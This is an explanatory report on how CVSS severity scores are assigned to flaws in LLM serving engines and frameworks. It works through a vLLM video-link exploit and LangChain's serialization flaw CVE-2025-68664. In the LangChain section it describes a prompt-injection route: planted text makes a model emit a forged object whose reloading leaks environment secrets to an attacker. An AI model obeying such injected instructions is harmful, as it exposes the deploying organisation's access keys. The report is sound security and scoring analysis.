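# Reasonable worst-case assumptions when scoring flaws in base models and LLM frameworks

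## What a severity score measures, and why shared components are hard to score

A severity score rates how much harm a software flaw could do as a single number. Security teams use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first, and most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scoring is fairly simple for a flaw in a finished product whose maker knows roughly how customers use it. It is harder for a flaw in a shared component, meaning a library or model that many applications build on, because the same flaw can be harmless in one application and critical in another. Applications based on large language models (LLMs) consist largely of shared components.

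One example is CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, an open-source engine that runs language models and answers users' requests. An attacker sends a vLLM server a link to a specially made video. The server fetches the video and leaks a memory address while processing it. The leak weakens address space layout randomization, a defence that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. A separate flaw, in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format, then lets the attacker write past the end of a block of memory and run commands on the machine. Red Hat's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-22778*, lists a score of 9.8, since the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user.

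According to GitLab's database of security advisories, the flaw affects only deployments that serve a video model. A company running a text-only chatbot on the same version of vLLM is therefore safe from this attack, while one that lets strangers submit video links could lose control of its server.

### The layers of an LLM application

An LLM application is a stack of parts from different makers. The usual division has five layers.

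| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights (the numbers that training produces), the tokenizer that splits text into units, and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that change behaviour) | The developer that trained the model, and anyone who later fine-tuned or repackaged it |
| Loading and serving software | Libraries such as PyTorch and vLLM | Open-source maintainers, and vendors that ship the software inside their own products |
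| Orchestration framework | Libraries such as LangChain, which connect models to prompts, tools and stored data | The framework's maintainers |
| Application | The user interface, login, instructions to the model, and permissions | The organisation that deploys it |
| Tools and data | Databases, mailboxes, documents, web pages | The deploying organisation in part, and in part outsiders, including anyone who can write a page that the application reads |

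When an organisation rents a model over the internet instead of running one itself, the provider controls both the model and the serving software, and the customer sees neither.

A weakness in one layer can take effect in another, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats models, adapters, tokenizers, servers and loading scripts as one supply chain. A file in a model repository can look like data but contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. A malicious adapter can change how a model behaves without changing the original weights, so inspecting those weights would miss it.

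Flaws in these shared parts are common. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) collected 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and, using its own division of the stack, placed 50.3% of them in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) looked only at packages from PyPI and NPM, the public repositories for Python and JavaScript code, and found 180 distinct vulnerabilities. Both counts depend on what people have looked for and reported, so a popular, closely watched project will contribute more than an obscure one with the same defects. The counts also don't show how many applications a given flaw puts in danger.

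### How a flaw gets a number and a score

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It gives each one a unique number and a public entry, called a CVE record, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (who can read information), integrity (whether data stays correct) or availability (whether the system keeps working). The second covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A model's developer and its customers may well disagree about whether a model that ignores its instructions has violated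 an implicit policy. The rules do not exempt AI, however. Whoever assigns CVE numbers may not decide a case solely on the type of technology, and the rules list artificial intelligence and machine learning among the examples.

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. They include software vendors, open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The CNA whose remit best fits a flaw, often the supplier of the faulty product, has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body within the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number.

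Under the program's rules, a CNA must assign one number to all products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code. Products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions share a number only if there is no secure way to use those functions. Otherwise, each product that uses them insecurely needs its own number. A CNA handling a report about an LLM framework may therefore have to judge whether the fault lies in the framework or in the applications that misuse it before anyone scores the flaw's severity.

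A CVE record must identify an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. It need not contain a severity score, although CNAs often add one. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, has long added its own scores. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST cut back this practice in 2026 for flaws that the CNA has already scored. Vendors that ship open-source code inside their products also publish scores. Red Hat's page for the vLLM flaw shows a score of 9.8 from Red Hat, 9.8 from the CVE record and none from NVD. Red Hat warns that scores can differ between vendors, because severity may depend on a component's version and how a vendor builds it.

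### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns and maintains CVSS. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, called metrics, and a published method turns the answers into a score. The current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has eleven base metrics. Five cover how easily an attacker can use the flaw (exploitability), and six cover what the attacker achieves (impact).

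| Metric in version 4.0 | Question | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Must the attacker get around a built-in defence? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Does the attack need particular conditions in the deployment, such as a race between two processes that the attacker must win? | None, Present |
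| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person take part? | None, Passive, Active |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | How badly does the system with the flaw suffer? | High, Low, None |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability of subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | How badly do other systems suffer? | High, Low, None |

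CVSS version 3.1, from 2019, is still widely used, and Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* notes that many vendors and registries are in no hurry to switch to a newer version. Version 3.1 has a metric called Scope. According to CERT/CC's *Scope*, its value is Changed when a flaw in one component can affect resources beyond that component's own authority, and Unchanged otherwise. Version 4.0 drops Scope and rates harm to the vulnerable system and to subsequent systems separately.

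The answers form a short string, the vector. Red Hat's vector for the vLLM flaw uses version 3.1 and opens with the four metrics on exploitability:

`CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`

The metrics follow the version number in abbreviated form. The attacker works over a network (AV:N), meets low complexity (AC:L), and needs no privileges (PR:N) and no help from a user (UI:N). Scope is unchanged (S:U), and the loss of confidentiality (C:H), integrity (I:H) and availability (A:H) is high. These three High values, which the 9.8 alone doesn't show, must describe the leak and the decoder flaw in combination, because a leaked memory address would by itself harm only confidentiality. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) permits combined scores of this kind but says the analyst should also list each flaw's own score. Red Hat names the second flaw but gives only the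 combined score.

Scores fall into five bands: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). The words are optional, and some vendors use them in their own way. Kaspersky cites two Microsoft flaws from June 2025, one scored 8.8 and labelled "Important", the other scored 8.1 and labelled "Critical". Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of metric values but only 101 possible scores, so very different flaws can get the same score. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

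The base metrics are one of three groups that determine the final number:

- **Base metrics** describe the flaw in general. The vendor or a vulnerability analyst usually supplies them.
- **Threat metrics**, which version 3.1 calls Temporal, describe what attackers are currently doing. Version 4.0 has just one, Exploit Maturity, which separates flaws that attackers have used from those with only a public demonstration and those with neither.
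- **Environmental metrics** describe one deployment. The organisation that runs the software can replace any base value with a value that fits its own setup, and can state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it.

The supplemental metrics, a fourth group in version 4.0, add information such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, but they never change the score.

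In version 4.0, an empty field in the threat or environmental group raises the score. An empty Exploit Maturity field is scored as if attacks were under way, although FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at only three to five percent. If nobody states how much confidentiality matters, the flaw is scored as if it matters greatly. FIRST therefore wants publishers to label each score with the metric groups used, such as CVSS-B for base metrics alone or CVSS-BTE for all three. Most published scores are CVSS-B. NVD, for instance, assesses only base metrics.

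### Severity and risk

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Severity concerns what a flaw allows an attacker to do, while risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation could lose. A critical flaw in a vLLM server may pose very little risk if the server is an isolated test machine with no real data. FIRST advises against judging risk from the base score alone, and considers a score that fully uses all three metric groups much closer to risk. Even that score omits the number of customers an attack would reach, the money a breach would cost and the regulations that apply.

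Many organisations nonetheless set repair deadlines by base score. Kaspersky describes a study by the security company Orange Cyberdefense of a firm that has 8,000 known vulnerabilities and must fix every one that scores 8 or more. Under version 4.0, 33% of the flaws, about 2,640, had base scores that high. Taking the availability of exploits into account, which does not change a flaw's severity, reduced the share to 8%, or about 640. Under version 3.1, the same adjustment reduced it from 18% to 10%. About three quarters of the urgent work under version 4.0 came from treating every flaw as if attackers were already using it.

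### What a library lacks

The base metrics are designed for flaws in a system, which FIRST describes as computing logic that runs in an environment with a coherent function and a set of security policies. A server or workstation fits this description, but a library does not until a program loads it. On its own, a library has no network connection, login page, privileges or customer records, although the metrics cover all of these. Whether an attacker can reach a faulty function in LangChain over a network depends on what the application passes to that function. How much the attacker gains depends on the application's permissions and the data it can access.

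FIRST treats a component that serves only one product as part of that product, so an analyst scores a smart speaker and its dedicated database together. This rule does not help with vLLM, PyTorch or a widely used model, because each serves many products that have little else in common.

The people who write the first score are also far along the supply chain from those who know the missing facts. FIRST describes a chain that runs from the library's maintainer, through the operating system's distributor and one or more product makers, to the customer. It considers the last product maker before the customer best placed to judge how urgent a flaw is, but the maintainer often has to publish first. FIRST says vendors tend to issue only base scores for the same reason, since they may not know how their customers deploy the product. For libraries, FIRST's convention is that the analyst assumes a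 reasonable worst case and, where possible, states the assumptions. The makers of products that contain the library then score the flaw again for their own use of it.

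## How the reasonable worst-case rule fills in each metric

FIRST sets out the convention for libraries in section 3.9 of its user guide for CVSS 4.0. It says that the flaw "must" be rescored in each product, but only that an analyst "should" assume the reasonable worst case and explain that assumption in writing. The explanation matters because a CVSS vector has no field for it. `AV:N` looks the same whether the flaw is in a server that listens on the internet or in a library that the analyst has imagined inside such a server. Only the written summary can record the difference, so a tool that copies just the vector loses it.

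The principle applies to finished products as well as libraries. FIRST's specification for version 3.1 already had every base score assume a reasonable worst-case impact, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps that wording. A product maker that rescores a library flaw therefore makes its own assumptions about its customers, but it has more information to base them on, since a finished product usually has default settings, a login and a normal way of running.

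### The image-conversion library

FIRST illustrates the rule with an imaginary library that converts images. Programs that accept images from untrusted sources over a network would reasonably use such a library, and in the reasonable worst case they pass the images to it without validating them. The analyst therefore sets Attack Vector to Network and explains this assumption in the summary of the flaw. The library might run with normal or high privileges, and FIRST tells the analyst to assume high privileges, which increase the impact.

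The maker of a product that contains the library replaces these assumptions with facts. If the product uses the library only on local files, Attack Vector becomes Local. If the product never calls the faulty function, or doesn't support the mode that triggers the flaw, an attacker can't exploit the flaw and the product scores 0. A text-only chatbot would score 0 for the vLLM video flaw for the same reason.

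A product maker that publishes a base score of 0.0 is telling its customers that they don't need to act on the flaw, because FIRST doesn't allow that score for an affected system. FIRST counts a system as affected if its user or operator must do something about the flaw.

FIRST gives no scores for the image library, but its guide for CVSS consumers describes a flaw with a matching profile. An attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account or help from a user, and gain complete control of the device. FIRST scores this flaw at 9.3, or 8.6 if Attack Vector is changed to Local. So an image-library flaw of this kind would score 9.3 in general, 8.6 in a product that reads only local files, and 0 in one that never calls the faulty function.

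### What the analyst assumes for each metric

The image example establishes the attack vector and the surrounding program's privileges. For everything else, the analyst has to combine the library rule with the definitions in FIRST's specification.

For **Attack Vector**, the analyst assumes the most distant attacker who could reach the library through a plausible program. FIRST scores remote attacks higher because more people can attack over a network than can physically touch a device. But if a function reads only a settings file that an administrator writes by hand, the value stays Local, because no plausible program would fill that file from the internet.

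The worst-case rule has less effect on **Attack Complexity**, which covers built-in defences that the attacker must get around, because analysts already assume for any flaw that the attacker knows the target's general configuration and default defences. Defences that one organisation adds, such as a custom firewall filter, count only in the environmental score. The analyst likewise assumes that images go unchecked. Some programs will check them, but the analyst cannot rely on this and so cannot use it to raise the complexity to High. Standard protections still count, so if an exploit works only after the attacker defeats address space layout randomization, the complexity is High for a library too.

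**Attack Requirements** is harder to reconcile with the rule. An analyst sets it to Present when an attack depends on specific conditions in the deployment, but FIRST also says to assume that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. Taken literally, this would mean that analysts would rarely choose Present. FIRST's two examples of Present are a race condition that the attacker must win and an attack that requires a position on the network path between the victim and a server. Both obstacles remain even when every setting favours the attacker, which suggests that a required setting alone does not justify Present. Under version 4.0, an analyst scoring the vLLM flaw would therefore assume that the server hosts a video model and leave Attack Requirements at None.

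**Privileges Required** measures the access an attacker must have before the attack. The privileges of the program that contains the library affect the impact instead. The worst case assumes an attacker with no privileges and a program with many. Section 3.9 does not mention this metric, but the value None follows from the assumption that strangers can submit images. FIRST also recommends None for most file-parsing flaws in PDF readers. An account that attackers can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege.

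The reasonable worst case does not always set Privileges Required to None. FIRST gives the example of a component that by default reserves a function for highly privileged users, and a customer whose system grants administrative rights without any login. The base value is High, and the customer changes it to None in the environmental score, which raises the result. A base score can therefore understate the danger in a real deployment, even when it assumes the reasonable worst case.

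For **User Interaction**, the image library's value is None, because a server that converts pictures as they arrive needs no help from anyone. FIRST's documents are not quite consistent about desktop programs in which a person opens the file. The specification lists importing a file in a specific manner under Active, while the consumer guide describes document-based attacks as typically Passive.

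The **impact metrics** depend heavily on the assumed privileges. If a flaw gives an attacker control of a program that has high privileges, the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is High. But a flaw that can only crash the library affects only availability, whatever the program's privileges. FIRST counts only what the attack adds, so if an attacker could already read some data and gains the ability to change it, the impact is on integrity only.

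Analysts leave the three metrics for subsequent systems at None unless the flaw causes harm outside the vulnerable system. The library rule does not require them to imagine neighbouring systems. In an example from FIRST, a flaw in a PDF reader that exposes other files on the same operating system has no subsequent impact. A flaw in a virtual machine that exposes files on the host computer does count as subsequent impact.

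The next table shows how much each assumption contributes to the score when a flaw gives an attacker full control of the program. Each row after the first changes one fact and leaves the rest at the worst case. The scores use the version 3.1 formula, which has no Attack Requirements metric.

| Fact about the product | Change to the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every worst-case assumption holds | None | 9.8 |
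| The attacker needs a basic account | PR:L | 8.8 |
| A person must open the file | UI:R | 8.8 |
| The program reads only local files | AV:L | 8.4 |
| The attacker must get around a defence | AC:H | 8.1 |
| The program has few privileges | C:L/I:L/A:L | 7.3 |

The program's privileges make the largest difference, 2.5 points, and a library's maintainer usually cannot see them. A product that differs from the worst case in all five ways scores 4.2.

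### How the rule developed

CVSS 2.0 had no rule for scoring flaws in libraries. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky's *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0* gave analysts rules for other unknowns, but not all of them assumed the worst case. It recommended assuming the privileges "most commonly used" for a program that can run with different privileges, even if these fall short of good practice. If attackers could exploit a flaw in several ways, it recommended scoring the one with the greatest impact, even if another was more common or easier. For example, an Apache web server flaw scored 6.4 if the attacker used it to run code and 7.8 if the attacker used it to shut the server down, so its base score was 7.8.

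Mell and colleagues also scored a flaw in the Windows library that handles a data format called ASN.1. The flaw let remote attackers run code with administrative privileges, and it received the maximum score of 10.0. Scoring it took little guesswork because the library was part of one vendor's operating systems.

Version 2.0 rated malicious files as network attacks. Mell and colleagues recommended Network for flaws in office suites, image viewers and media players because people receive such files by email or download them from websites. FIRST reversed this in version 3.0 by reserving Network for software bound to the network. The security company Tripwire singled out the new guidance in an article criticizing that version.

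The library rule first appeared in version 3.1, which FIRST released in June 2019. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* (FIRST, 2019) lists it as new and already contains the image-conversion example. Two other changes in that release also affected libraries. In version 3.0, a flaw could score a higher attack complexity if exploiting it required particular configuration settings. FIRST removed this in version 3.1 and told analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration if it is reasonable. FIRST also began to allow several base scores for one flaw where product versions, platforms or operating systems differ, but anyone who publishes only one must publish the highest. FIRST did not allow separate scores for different uses of the same library.

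Version 4.0 repeats the library rule almost word for word, but more of the text around it changed. FIRST added a definition of "reasonable worst-case" to the glossary and removed the guide's explanation of which configurations are unreasonable. It also gave the threat metrics more influence, in response to complaints that many base scores were too high.

Under version 2.0, analysts assumed the most common privileges, but they now assume high privileges for any library that might run with them.

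### Conflicts with the rest of the guide

In section 3.5 of the version 4.0 guide, FIRST appears to contradict the image example. It says analysts should choose Network or Adjacent only for a flaw "bound to the network stack". A flaw in parsing documents is typically Local, even if the victim gets the document from a website. An image library also parses files and has no network connection of its own, so a flaw in one seems to be Local under section 3.5 but is Network under section 3.9.

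Section 3.12 resolves much of the conflict by basing the attack vector on which system receives the malicious data. If a web browser downloads a document, saves it and starts a separate word processor that has the flaw, the attack vector is Local. If the flaw is in the browser itself or in one of its plugins, the attack vector is Network. A faulty library inside a web service is like the plugin, because the service that receives the picture also contains the faulty code, so the attack vector is Network. The same library inside a desktop image viewer is like the word processor, so the attack vector is Local. The value therefore depends on which program the analyst has in mind, and under section 3.9 the analyst scoring the library picks the web service.

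This works less well when developers divide the work between programs. Suppose a web service saves each uploaded picture to disk and starts a separate program to convert it. Section 3.12 points to Local because one system receives the data and another contains the flaw. If the developers had built the same conversion code into the service as a library, the section would point to Network, even though the attacker uploads the same picture. FIRST allows an analyst to treat two components as one system when one exists only to serve the other, but a general-purpose converter fits that description poorly.

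Libraries that load model files raise the same problem. A developer who downloads and opens a model is much like someone opening a document, which suggests Local. A hosting company that automatically loads whatever its customers upload is closer to the image server, which suggests Network. Under the library rule, the base score reflects the hosting company's use as long as such a company would plausibly use the library.

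The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint objects to the Local rating for malicious files in general, since the attacker is rarely local. It notes that under version 3, an ordinary local privilege escalation, in which someone already on a machine gains more rights, scores 8.4, higher than running code through a malicious PDF. But 8.4 fits a local attacker who needs no account. FIRST's own example of an attacker with a basic local account scores 7.8, and the formula gives the same score for a malicious PDF that takes over the victim's machine. Flashpoint is still right that attackers often reach local software remotely.

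Choosing Network or Local now affects the score less than it used to. The table compares the two for a flaw that gives an attacker full control without an account or any help from a user.

| CVSS version | Network | Local | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 3.1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 4.0 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

Even the smallest of these differences, 0.7 points, separates Critical from High. According to Flashpoint, many organisations will patch only critical flaws outside their regular schedule, so that difference can determine whether a flaw is fixed immediately.

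A second conflict concerns impact. In section 3.3, FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, but an analyst scoring a library assumes high privileges without knowing whether any given program has them.

FIRST illustrates the limit with a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. An attacker with that password might log in and take over the machine. But the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality. FIRST scores this flaw at 7.5 in its version 3.1 guide. If the analyst had assumed a login prompt and counted a full takeover, the score would have been 9.8.

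The two instructions are compatible if they apply to different steps. The analyst first imagines a plausible program that uses the library, including the program's privileges, and then counts only what the flaw itself would give an attacker in that program. The steps are not always easy to separate, because the privileges and a reachable login prompt are both facts about the deployment. FIRST lets the analyst assume the privileges but not the prompt, and does not explain the difference. For a library that leaks passwords or access keys, assuming a reachable prompt could change the score by more than two points.

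### Three readings of "reasonable"

FIRST has defined "reasonable" twice, but neither definition sets a limit on how bad a case an analyst should assume. In the version 3.1 glossary, FIRST calls something reasonable if most informed people would consider it "just, rational, appropriate, ordinary or usual in the circumstances". These adjectives can conflict, since running a program with administrator rights may be usual without being appropriate. Mell and colleagues recognised this when they separated common practice from good practice.

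The version 4.0 glossary defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible path to exploitation left after the analyst has discounted "unreasonable high-impact low-likelihood paths". FIRST adds that it is something an experienced analyst could reasonably foresee and that would require a security team to respond, not a prediction. A footnote refers to foreseeability in US law. The definition relies on the word "unreasonable" to exclude far-fetched attacks and gives no threshold for how unlikely a path must be to be excluded.

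FIRST's texts support at least three readings:

- **Possible:** the analyst scores the most dangerous deployment that someone could foreseeably build. The instruction on privileges fits this reading, since it is enough that a library "might" run with high privileges.
- **Common:** the analyst scores a dangerous deployment that is also typical. In its consumer guide of January 2026, FIRST describes the reasonable worst case as a plausible, high-impact scenario that matches how people typically deploy and attack the software. The same guide also says that vendors' base scores cover worst cases across their entire customer base, which is closer to the first reading.
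- **Supported:** the analyst scores the most dangerous deployment that the supplier permits. This reading comes from version 3.1, in which FIRST excluded configurations that deliberately disable security features or that the vendor explicitly says nobody should use.

The choice can matter more than any single metric. Suppose that most programs using an image library are desktop photo editors, while a few web services use it to convert uploads from strangers and run with administrator rights. The library's manual tells operators of web services to require a login and to run the library under a restricted account. A flaw lets a malicious image take control of the program. Under version 3.1, with Scope unchanged, the three readings give these scores:

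| Reading | Deployment that the analyst scores | Exploitability | All three impacts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Web service, no login, administrator rights | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` | High | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Common | Desktop editor in which a person opens the file | `AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R` | High | 7.8 (High) |
| Supported | Web service with a login and a restricted account | `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N` | Low | 6.3 (Medium) |

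This problem doesn't arise in FIRST's example. Converting images from strangers is a possible and common use of an image library, and FIRST mentions no warning against it, so all three readings lead to Network.

For version 4.0, the best guide is the glossary's test of what an experienced analyst could foresee. This test is closest to the first reading, but it excludes deployments that hardly anyone would build. A supplier's warning no longer rules out a deployment by itself, because the current guide lacks the passage that allowed this. The warning may still be evidence of what people are likely to do, though suppliers and researchers often disagree about how much weight to give it. Whichever reading an analyst adopts, stating the assumed deployment, such as "assumes a web service that converts uploads from strangers with administrator rights", lets a product maker see which parts of the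 score to change.

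## A framework bug scored step by step: LangChain's serialization flaw

CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in langchain-core, LangChain's central package, that lets attackers read access keys and other secrets from applications that use the package in certain ways. Readers can check its scoring assumptions against real code, which they can't do with FIRST's imaginary image library. GitHub scored the flaw at 9.3 and NVD at 8.2, although their vectors differ by a single letter.

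LangChain's maintainers published their advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), on GitHub on 23 December 2025. GitHub also hosts LangChain's code and was the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the flaw.

### How user data passes for a trusted object

LangChain often saves objects, such as messages and prompts, as plain data (serialization) and rebuilds them later (deserialization). In the Python version, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` serialize objects, and `load()` and `loads()` deserialize them.

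Saved data often contains dictionaries, which are sets of named values. Some hold ordinary data, and others represent saved LangChain objects, which LangChain marks with a reserved key, "lc". If a dictionary has this key and the expected structure, the loading code builds the object it describes. Otherwise, the code treats the dictionary as ordinary data.

This works only if outsiders cannot add the mark, but a user may be able to store any key in a message's free-form fields, such as metadata. The saving code therefore has to escape the reserved key by wrapping any user dictionary that contains "lc", so that the loading code treats it as plain data. `dumps()` and `dumpd()` left out this step, so a user's dictionary could be saved as data and loaded as a LangChain object.

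A researcher at the security company Cyata reported the flaw. According to Cyata (2025), it went unnoticed for two and a half years, partly because people looking for deserialization flaws study the code that loads data, and the missing step was in the code that saves it. An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself.

A forged object can do two kinds of harm. First, it can make the application fetch one of its own secrets. LangChain has a type of saved object that stands for a secret, and the loading code can replace it with the value of an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store access keys for model providers and databases in these variables. Second, a forged object can make the application construct other objects from packages that LangChain trusts, with parameters the attacker chooses. Cyata found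 that most of these objects are harmless to construct, but some make network calls or work with files.

The secret then has to reach the attacker. In a simple route that Cyata describes, the application returns the rebuilt object to the attacker, for instance in a conversation's history. Another route works even if the attacker never sees the application's output. It uses a class in LangChain's package for Amazon's cloud services that contacts a server as soon as the application creates an object of that class. The attacker can choose the server and have a secret sent with the request. This route works only if LangChain trusts the Amazon package. Cyata lists that package as trusted, but GitHub's advisory lists only three trusted packages, all of them LangChain's general ones.

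GitHub considers the model's own replies the most common way in. A reply reaches LangChain as text with some extra fields, including `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, and an attacker can influence these fields through prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in a chat message, or in a web page or document that the application will read.
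2. The model follows it, and one of the extra fields in its reply contains a dictionary with the reserved key.
3. LangChain saves the reply, for example while streaming events to another part of the application.
4. LangChain loads the reply again and builds the forged object.

An attacker who can write to a metadata field directly does not need the model's help.

### What an application must do to be exposed

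Installing a vulnerable version of langchain-core does not by itself expose an application. GitHub lists twelve uses that do:

- **Streaming and history:** The application uses version 1 of `astream_events`, `astream_log` or `RunnableWithMessageHistory`. All three save data internally, so a developer may not realise that the application serializes anything. Version 2 of `astream_events` is safe.
- **Saving and reloading:** The application calls `dumps()` or `dumpd()` on data that includes untrusted content, then `load()` or `loads()` on the result.
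- **Loading untrusted data:** The application passes untrusted data straight to `load()` or `loads()`, or loads it through one of seven other features. These include caches, document stores and LangChain Hub, a site where people share prompts.

The missing escape does not explain all twelve. If an application downloads a shared object that an attacker wrote, the attacker can put the reserved key in the file, and escaping in the application's own saving code would not help. The maintainers therefore also changed the loading code so that, by default, it builds only a restricted set of classes and no longer reads secrets from the environment.

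Before the fix, the setting that controls secrets, `secrets_from_env`, was on by default, so an application was open to secret theft unless its developer had turned the setting off.

The next table lists the conditions that must hold for an attacker to steal a secret and where each appears in the CVSS 3.1 vector.

| Condition | Place in the vector |
|---|---|
| The application runs langchain-core older than 0.3.81, or a 1.x version older than 1.2.5 | None; the CVE record lists affected versions separately |
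| It uses one of the twelve affected features | None; the analyst assumes it |
| An outsider can influence the data | Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction |
| The loading code reads secrets from the environment | None; the analyst assumes it |
| The environment contains a valuable secret | Confidentiality |
| The secret can reach the attacker | None directly; a High value for Confidentiality presupposes it |

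Half of the conditions have no metric of their own in the vector. Two of these, the features an application uses and its setting for secrets, largely determine whether it is at risk. FIRST tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that an attack requires, so the score would probably have been the same if `secrets_from_env` had been off by default, even though far fewer applications would have been exposed.

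GitHub states several of its assumptions under "key severity factors" in the advisory. It says that applications are vulnerable even if they trust only their own saved data, that theft of secrets depends on the old default, and that attackers can control some model output through prompt injection. This is close to the written explanation that FIRST asks for. But the description in the CVE record, which NVD reproduces, covers only the missing escape and the fixed versions. It does not mention secrets, environment variables or model output, so someone who reads only NVD's entry cannot tell what the High value for Confidentiality refers to.

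### Choosing the metric values

GitHub's vector uses version 3.1. It opens with `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` for exploitability and ends with `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` for scope and impact.

GitHub does not explain the individual values, but most follow from the library rule. A public chatbot built on LangChain is a plausible worst case. Anyone on the internet can send it text (AV:N) without an account (PR:N), and the attacker uses the chatbot directly, so no one else has to take part (UI:N). If the attacker instead hid the instruction in a web page and waited for someone to ask the chatbot to summarize it, an analyst could argue for User Interaction: Required.

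Low attack complexity (AC:L) is easier to question. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* reserves Low for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, and High for attacks whose success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. A model might fail to follow the injected instruction or garble the dictionary, which suggests High for the route that GitHub calls the most common. Low fits an attacker who can write to a metadata field directly. If an analyst scored only the route through the model and chose High, GitHub's 9.3 would fall to 7.5.

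Confidentiality is High because FIRST allows that value when an attacker obtains only some restricted information but the loss has a direct, serious impact. FIRST's examples are an administrator's password and a web server's private encryption keys, and an access key for a paid model or a database is similar. Integrity is Low, meaning the attacker can change some data but only to a limited extent or without controlling the consequences. This fits an attacker who can construct objects from a fixed set of packages. Availability is None because nothing in the advisory suggests that the attack stops the application from working.

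### From vector to score

To turn the vector into a score, FIRST assigns a number to each metric value:

| Metric value | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector: Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity: Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required: None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction: None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality: High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: Low | 0.22 |
| Availability: None | 0 |

The numbers go into the base formula. ISS stands for impact sub-score, and Roundup means rounding up to one decimal place.

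```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If Scope is Unchanged:
    Impact = 6.42 × ISS
    Score  = Roundup(minimum of 10 and (Impact + Exploitability))

If Scope is Changed:
    Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
    Score  = Roundup(minimum of 10 and 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability))
```

If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

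The first two lines give the same results for GitHub and NVD:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
```

The ISS formula gives each additional kind of harm less weight than it would have alone. Low integrity impact on its own would give an ISS of 0.22, but here it adds only about 0.10 to the 0.56 from confidentiality.

The results diverge once Scope enters the calculation:

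| Step | NVD, Scope Unchanged | GitHub, Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217 | 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.717 |
| Impact + Exploitability | 8.104 | 8.604 |
| Multiplied by 1.08 | Does not apply | 9.293 |
| Score | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Before rounding, the gap is 1.19 points. The different impact formula accounts for 0.50 points and the 1.08 multiplier for the other 0.69. The term raised to the fifteenth power subtracts less than 0.004 here and matters only when the impact is close to the maximum. CVSS rounds up, so 8.104 becomes 8.2, where ordinary rounding would give 8.1. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* uses the same constants as FIRST, so the arithmetic doesn't explain the two organisations' disagreement about the flaw.

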